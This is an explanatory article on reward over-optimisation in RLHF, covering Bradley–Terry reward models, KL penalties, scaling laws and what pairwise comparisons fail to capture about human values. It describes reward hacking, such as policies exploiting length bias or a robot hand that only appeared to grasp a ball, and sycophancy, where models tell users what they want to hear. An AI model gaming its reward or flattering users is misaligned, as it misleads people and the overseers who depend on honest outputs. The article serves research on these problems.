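# Richer Human Feedback for Eliciting Values and Reducing Reward Over-optimisation

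## What is a learned reward model, and when is it over-optimised?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a formula, such as how useful an answer is or how faithful a summary is. A person who sees two answers side by side can usually say which is better, even without being able to say why. But training needs far more judgements than people could supply, so developers collect a limited number and fit a separate model, called the reward model, to predict the rest. During training, the reward model scores every new output in place of people.

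A bare choice between two outputs records little of what a person values. A reward model trained on such choices also only approximates them, so a model trained hard against it can produce outputs that score highly but are poor. Researchers have proposed several richer kinds of feedback to help, including adaptive questions, open conversation, written critiques, explicit scoring criteria and judgements that people make after seeing the consequences. The case for these methods rests on two claims: that they capture people's values better, and that a model can be trained harder against the resulting reward before its outputs get worse. Because of how RLHF works, evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other.

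### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a model that already imitated human-written summaries. Researchers usually call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

For each post, paid labellers saw two summaries and picked the better one. One post came from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. Summary B accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. Each judgement is a pairwise comparison, and the reward model learns only from which summary was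 chosen.

To turn choices into scores, RLHF borrows a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

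Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

The reward model is itself a language model, with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training tries to make the following loss small:

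$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen summary 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen summary 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. Minimising this loss over tens of thousands of comparisons moves the scores towards agreement with the labellers. The trained model can then score any summary, including kinds that no labeller saw.

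### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right.

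The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, restate:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one output scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or a mistake in the reward model, so a weak penalty (a small $\beta$) is risky.

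Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that involves no further training. The developer draws $n$ outputs from the unchanged model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. Papers usually compute the KL divergence of this procedure as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.2 nats for 8 samples and 5.2 nats for 512. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the samples, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers and moderate $n$.

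### The shape of over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the imperfect score that training raises, and the gold reward is whatever researchers treat as the truth. At first, both rise with training. Over-optimisation is the stage after the gold reward peaks, when more training lowers it while still raising the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a recent survey, still defines the problem by this pattern.

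Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked perfectly, so choosing the top-scoring one can never do systematic harm. The same paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection at the time of use, in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

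Stiennon and colleagues found this rise and fall early on with human labellers. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation they got worse while the reward model's predictions kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. The most heavily optimised policies had moved as far as 250 nats from the starting policy, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies in the paper's main results.

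Some of the reward models' exploitable weaknesses were easy to find. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, so length by itself was earning reward. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller reward model gave a summary a higher score in about two cases out of three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. Enough optimisation against rewards like these would push a policy towards long summaries that end with a question.

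Over-optimisation also happens with metrics that are not learned. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n against ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Measuring the curve without people

Tracing such a curve in detail takes an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured the gold score at every stage.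 Gold scores need no human judgements, so the researchers could measure as often as they liked.

They found that simple formulas fit the gold reward well if one works with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The coefficient $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning it is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They estimated $a$ and $b$ separately for the two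 methods, and values from one formula can't be used in the other.

For example, if a best-of-n case had $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats. By the usual formula for the divergence, that means picking the best of about 1,400 samples.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
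| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Sixteen samples already deliver about four fifths of the achievable gain. Past the peak the decline is slow, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$: a million samples still leave the output slightly better than sixteen do. (These figures inherit Beirami and colleagues' caveat. If the model often repeats itself, the true divergence at a given $n$ is smaller.)

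Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

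Their result on the KL penalty gives more reason to question standard practice. In their set-up, the penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. The result also does not prove that the penalty is useless, since stopping early is valuable if one knows where gold reward peaks.

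Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. Divergence in nats is therefore not a suitable measure for comparing the two methods. They look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed something similar with human judges, who found the two methods' summaries about equal in quality at equal proxy reward.

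Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will make the policy's answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random noise in the proxy can have a milder effect. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing outputs with high proxy scores partly selects for noise. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of each apparent gain is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall.

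Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on the same Reddit summaries and found the same hump-shaped curve in all three. With a loose limit on divergence, performance often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, with verdicts from the language model GPT-4 as the gold reward, but a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula deserves less trust than the general shape.

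Other researchers have tried to extend how far a policy can be optimised before its true reward starts to fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines the scores of several reward models. Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect on $a$ and $b$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

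$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

In a simple model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about the others. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly $s\sqrt{2\log m}$, so even perfect use of the comparisons cannot gain much more than $s\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. A separate argument shows that a policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller of these limits applies, so developers should increase $K$ in step with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 extra nats of optimisation.

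Aouad and colleagues tested the law by repeating Gao's design at a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they searched for the best $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the peak gold reward. They repeated this with the samples reweighted to approximate reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

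The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with noiseless labels, the range given in the paper's abstract, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well as its square root without noise (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noise. The experiments therefore establish that returns to more comparisons diminish very steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the square root.

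The fits also leave part of the law untested. They track the height of the peak as data grows, which bears on the $\log M$ term but only indirectly on the advice for setting $K$. The law is an upper bound on what the best policy can gain and has no term for the decline past the peak, so it supplements Gao's curve. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and used no human labels, and they leave both to future work.

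### Two different errors

The gap between a reward model's score and what a person values has two parts. Write $v$ for the value the person really places on an output, $h$ for the judgement they would give if asked, and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

$$v - \hat r = (v - h) + (h - \hat r)$$

The term $v - h$ is label error, which occurs when people's judgements differ from what they value because they are in a hurry, cannot check a claim, or are swayed by a confident tone. The term $h - \hat r$ is generalisation error, which occurs when the reward model gives a new output a score that people would not have given it. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both among the obstacles to reward modelling.

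The reward model that favoured long summaries more than people did shows generalisation error. As an example of label error, Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in 2017, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball, which the people judging it approved. Stiennon and colleagues describe a milder case in earlier work on summaries, where labellers gave high marks to outputs that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon's team therefore trained its labellers closely, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

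The two errors need different remedies. More comparisons and a larger reward model bring $\hat r$ closer to $h$, but they don't change $v - h$, so even a reward model that matched $h$ exactly would reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

An experiment with a simulated gold reward can measure only generalisation error. The gold model provides both the labels and the final score, so the labeller's judgement and the truth are the same by definition, and $v - h$ is zero. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The noisy labels in Aouad's experiments do little to change this. About a third of them differed from the noiseless labels, but the flips were random and depended on the gold scores, so they average out with enough data. If a labeller is consistently misled by confident prose, more data does not average out the errors.

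Using real people does not by itself solve this. In Stiennon's over-optimisation experiment, labellers both supplied the training choices and judged the results, so the decline they recorded again reflected a gap between the reward model and its labellers. Detecting label error requires a standard other than the original judgement, such as a more careful review or the eventual outcome.

A simulated labeller also does not always reproduce the over-optimisation curve that human labels would give. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on 10,000 human comparisons and on simulated ones, and saw over-optimisation with the human data too. A single prompt to GPT-4 matched human choices 65% of the time, about as often as people matched each other (66%), but it led to qualitatively different results on over-optimisation because its choices lacked human variability. To get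 realistic behaviour, the researchers had to build a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flip a quarter of the labels at random.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation use synthetic set-ups, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. This is a serious problem for evaluating richer feedback. A method that helps people express their values more accurately works by reducing label error, but gold-and-proxy experiments have no label error to reduce, so even a large improvement could leave the measured curve unchanged.

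## What do comparisons fail to record about people's values?

A pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information. It leaves out the person's reasons, how much they care, and the standard they had in mind. When a developer pools choices from many people, the differences between those people disappear too. More comparisons can make up for only some of these losses.

### The reasons for a choice

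A comparison records which answer a labeller chose, but not why. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller they can safely take, and a labeller prefers a friendly answer with the wrong dose to a curt one with the right dose. A labeller who missed the mistake would change their mind if someone pointed it out, but one who noticed it and cared more about tone would not.

A person's reason for choosing an answer also determines what the choice implies for other outputs. Two answers differ in many ways, and the reward model can learn which differences mattered only from other comparisons. If friendly answers in the dataset also tend to be longer, the choices alone may not show whether people preferred the friendliness or the length. This is one way a reward model can come to overrate long answers, as Stiennon's did.

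Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences people's overall ratings of a text. They asked crowdworkers to rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. A separate group recorded whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance or false statements. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

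Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Making false statements or misstating the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so this is weak evidence that they don't matter.

The low weight on false statements is ambiguous in the same way as the painkiller example. The people giving overall marks may not have minded the errors, or may not have noticed them. The second explanation has some support, since even workers who were explicitly looking for errors agreed with each other far less about false statements (0.64 on a standard measure of agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal. This evidence about comparisons is indirect, because workers gave marks rather than choosing between two texts, although they did see the texts two at a time.

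### The strength of a preference

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for the person choosing. For example, 60% of a chatbot's users might prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of benefit, while the other 40% prefer B by 10 units. If each person's less preferred answer is worth zero to them, A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B is much better on average even though most users prefer A.

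If everyone simply picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then puts A ahead by

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Optimisation enlarges this small gap. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Collecting more labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reveal the mistake, because people would make the same choices if the minority preferred B by 0.1 units instead of 10, in which case A would be better on average.

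*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case, in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who depended on the information lose a great deal.

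Both examples assume that one person's ten units can be weighed against another's one, which many economists and philosophers dispute. Pooling comparisons doesn't avoid that dispute, because it gives every choice the same weight, however much it mattered to the person who made it.

### The criterion, and the person applying it

Sometimes labellers disagree because they are answering different questions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons in which people chose the more helpful and honest answer, and others in which they chose the less harmful one. Developers often train a reward model on both kinds together, without indicating which question each labeller was answering.

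Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves. They then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
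| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost never ranked the harmful answer first, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still ranked the harmful answer first in a quarter of cases. A harmful answer that does what the user asked is, in one sense, more helpful than a refusal, and the combined data contained no rule for when harm should override that helpfulness.

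The loss is easy to repair in this dataset because the developers know which half each comparison came from and could train a separate reward model on each half. Developers can't do this when labellers interpret the same instructions differently, or when they differ in taste, income or politics, which few developers record for each choice.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied or their random mistakes. A reward model gives each output a single score, so it has to average over this hidden context. The researchers proved that the standard method does this with a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks outputs by their average chance of winning a comparison against the other outputs.

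The reason lies in the loss function. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of comparisons that output $a$ wins against output $b$. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the loss reaches its minimum when, for every output,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The fitted scores must match each output's total win rate, but they need not match its win rate against any particular other output. The left side increases with $r(a)$, so an output that wins more often overall gets a higher score.

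This is simple majority rule with two outputs, but it is less intuitive with three. Suppose 60% of people rank the outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although most people still prefer A to B and nobody thinks C is the best answer. Whether the reward model ranks A above B therefore depends on what else was in the dataset. It also depends on whether people answer sincerely. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

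The Borda count replaces the value a person places on an answer with that answer's rank among all the answers, then averages the ranks over people. A strong preference between two answers counts for more than a weak one only if other answers rank between the two, as C does for the minority here.

A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows how large the distortion can be. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, each is worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, an option is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average value therefore equals the number across the whole range, but the Borda count does not. Calculated from its definition, the Borda count is almost 0.9 just below the threshold, 0.45 at the threshold and only 0.55 at the top. The scores of an ordinary reward model followed the Borda count closely, so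 the option with the highest average value scored about the same as one worth 0.45.

Hidden context is harmless if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every output, because the Borda count then ranks outputs in the same order as their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can recover the order by average value from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data. The earlier example shows why, since the same choices fit a minority preference of 10 units or of 0.1.

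Average value is also not always the better goal. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme valuations, which hurts the low-income applicants but would also limit the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous tastes. The theorem is also an idealisation, because it assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real datasets compare a few answers to each prompt.

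As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context affected people's choices. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, although the data had no labels showing that it mixed two criteria. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4% in the better version, while agreement with people on helpfulness fell by only two points. The researchers did not train a policy on these rewards, so the results show how well the model ranks given answers, not whether the reward would survive optimisation. The method can also flag that people disagreed, but it cannot recover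 who disagreed or why.

### When style sways the judgement

Psychologists have good reason to doubt an assumption in the examples so far, that each person knows which output they prefer. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several known distortions. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop looking once they find something acceptable. Researchers have rarely applied the literature on these distortions to judgements of open-ended text.

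Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on one such distortion, the effect of a confident tone. They instructed language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the 1,500 resulting texts. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the truth, though they admit that this estimate is not strictly unbiased.

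Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in confident answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers. These results exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. Overall marks were also strongly correlated (0.68) with how assertive a text seemed, but the correlation doesn't show whether confidence raised the marks or good answers came across as confident.

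It's less clear whether training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Asking about each criterion separately does not fully protect against such effects. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also more often marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although the mismatched prompt should not have affected either judgement. Their bad overall impression of an answer had apparently influenced how they judged the specific criteria.

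Another bias is towards answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. They used a language model to describe the features of answers in existing human preference data, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimising against a reward model also sometimes made answers less truthful. The regression can't prove that agreement caused people's choices, but the separate test makes this more plausible.

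A larger recent experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with reference answers, on subjects such as deception by AI models and unsafe plans. The majority verdict of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time. The researchers chose datasets that AI models also found hard, so the error rate is not typical. But the result suggests that adding two more raters won't make a comparison reliable when the material is too difficult for all of them.

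When raters saw three candidate answers from a language model, their overall accuracy barely changed, but on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not establish that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so the model's answers may not account for all of that drop.

### Five limits on human supervision

A different form of feedback would not fix all of this. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in their 2026 preprint, *AI alignment is a human problem*. People's judgements are biased and shift with context. Their values differ, and they argue about them. Their limited attention restricts how much material they can get through. They struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, which matters most when they must judge advice without seeing its outcome. They can't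 verify work that exceeds their expertise.

Pairwise comparisons most clearly worsen the bottleneck of disagreement over values, because pooling the choices hides the disagreement. A longer answer form will not give labellers expertise they lack, such as knowledge of pharmacology. Limited attention can even make richer feedback worse than comparisons, since a labeller who has to write a paragraph about each output will get through fewer outputs.

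Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, turns this idea of limited capacity into mathematics. He treats the person as a communication channel with two stages:

$$U \to H \to Y$$

$U$ is what the person really wants in a given situation, $H$ is the judgement they form, and $Y$ is the feedback they give. By a basic theorem of information theory, the chain from $U$ to $H$ to $Y$ can't carry more information than the narrower of its two steps, so information that a person fails to consider when forming a judgement can't reappear in the feedback. If someone's judgement contains 3 bits about what they want and they click on one of two answers, the model gets 1 bit at most. If they write a paragraph instead, the model could get up to 3 bits, however good the paragraph is.

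Cao's main result is a floor under the average loss of any model that learns through this channel. Imagine $M$ equally likely sets of wants, each with an action that suits it. The right action costs at most $\varepsilon$ and a wrong one costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $C$ is the channel's capacity, then

$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

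whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 possibilities, $\log M$ is 10 bits. If the right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1, a capacity of 1 bit gives a floor of $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$, and a capacity of 4 bits lowers it to 0.5.

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, so Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the loss below the floor. This conclusion depends on his setup, in which each feedback signal concerns a freshly drawn target and the model must infer what the person wants from that signal alone. If a person's values stay the same from one question to the next, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle distinguish all 1,024 possibilities. The floor therefore limits what a single response can reveal, but repeated comparisons might still reveal stable values unless the person misses the same thing every time.

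Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling from a standard theorem about how well a trained model performs on new data. The ceiling equals the training loss plus a term that grows with how much information the model absorbed from its data, which Cao limits using the same capacity $C$. The ceiling is much weaker than the floor, because under this limit capacity alone adds at least $\sqrt{C/2}$ to it, with $C$ in nats, however many labels there are. A capacity of 1 bit adds at least 0.59, and at 2 nats or more the ceiling is at least 1, which is already the maximum possible loss. The ceiling also rises as the channel improves, so it isn't an argument for richer feedback.

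Cao explains that the floor and the ceiling apply to the same quantity only if the training data come from the same artificial mixture of $M$ targets and the developer can relate the true loss to the feedback. Nobody has measured $C$ for a real labelling task, and Cao lists this as future work. He also suggests that once a model has extracted everything useful from the feedback, further training can only fit quirks of the channel, such as a preference for flattery. This would explain over-optimisation and fits the evidence on sycophancy, but the theorems do not show that it happens in practice.

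### Are preferences the right thing to record?

Cao assumes there is a target $U$ that perfect feedback would transmit. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that even a complete and accurate record of someone's preferences would not express the content of their values.

People evaluate things with concepts such as cruelty, fairness and dignity. Philosophers call these "thick" concepts because they describe and judge at the same time. A preference ordering records only the judgement that one thing is better than another, without the description. For example, two patients may both want a frank prognosis from their doctor, one because withholding it would be disrespectful and the other because they need to know whether to sell a house. Someone who saw only their choice would not know what either of them valued.

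The paper also objects to giving each outcome a single score, because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A person torn between advice to stay near an ailing parent and advice to take a job abroad may pick either if forced to choose, which looks like indifference in the data. A standard way to tell the two apart is to improve one option slightly, such as by raising the job's pay. An indifferent person would then choose the improved option, while someone facing incommensurable values may remain just as torn. If people choose the better-paid job over the original one 95% of the time, but still split evenly when choosing between either job and staying near the parent, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three results.

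Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational choice theory provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. Under that theory, a preference for answers that demean a third party is as valid an input as any other. They would rather align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

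A defender of comparisons can accept most of this and still argue, with some force, that preferences are evidence about values. For example, asking the two patients about an illness where nothing depends on the prognosis would distinguish them, because only the one who cares about respect would still insist on hearing it. Comparisons can also expose incommensurable values, as in the case of the improved job offer. The Bradley–Terry score then fails to represent what the choices revealed, but that is a fault in the model, not the data.

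But the comparison that separates the patients is useful only because someone already had both explanations in mind. Pairs drawn from a policy's ordinary outputs would rarely isolate the difference, while a patient could state it in one sentence. The reply also works only if the values exist before anyone asks, and some preferences may form only while a person is answering. Nor does it answer the objection about acceptability, since no number of choices can establish that people ought to have made them.

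### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

Defenders of comparisons have a more technical reply to the objection that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. In the invented case, everyone always picked the answer they preferred, but real people are inconsistent. If they are more consistent when they care more, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then how often they choose an answer gives some information about how strongly they prefer it.

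The defenders' claim about noise holds in the invented case if each user follows the Bradley–Terry model individually. Users who prefer A by 1 unit then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 choose it almost always. A's share of the pooled choices falls to 0.6 × 73%, or about 44%, so B wins, which is the right result.

However, if the majority prefers A by 2 units instead of 1, its members choose A 88% of the time, and A wins again with 53% of the votes, even though the average benefit still favours B by 4 to 1.2. Strengthening the minority's preference can't make B win, because its members already choose B almost every time.

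Keeping each person's choices separate would help, but very strong preferences would still be hard to measure directly. When two answers are 10 units apart, a person picks the less preferred one about once in 22,000 choices, and when they are 8 units apart, about once in 3,000. No labeller will answer the same question often enough to measure either rate. A better approach is to compare each answer with others close to it and add up the gaps. For example, ten steps of 1 unit, each producing a 73% preference, add up to 10 units. This works only if suitable intermediate answers exist and the same person judges all of them.

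Inferring the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer also works only if the noise model is correct. The Bradley–Terry formula measures the gap in value between two answers relative to how noisy the labeller's choices are. A careful labeller with a mild preference and a hasty one with a strong preference can both choose the same answer 73% of the time, and the formula then gives them the same gap.

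The evidence on style points to a more serious problem, which is that people choose consistently when a difference is easy to see, whether or not it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but labellers may split evenly between two answers that differ in a drug dose few of them can check. The formula would give the spelling far more weight than the dose. The results of Hosking and colleagues fit this pattern, since refusals were easy to spot and weighed heavily, while factual errors were hard to spot and weighed little. They also found that a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. This breaks the condition under which hidden context is harmless, because the noise then differs between answers.

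Agreement between raters is also a weak guide to whether they are right. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, if we pair a question the raters got right with one they got wrong, there is only a 64% chance that they agreed more closely on the first, compared with 50% if agreement were unrelated to correctness.

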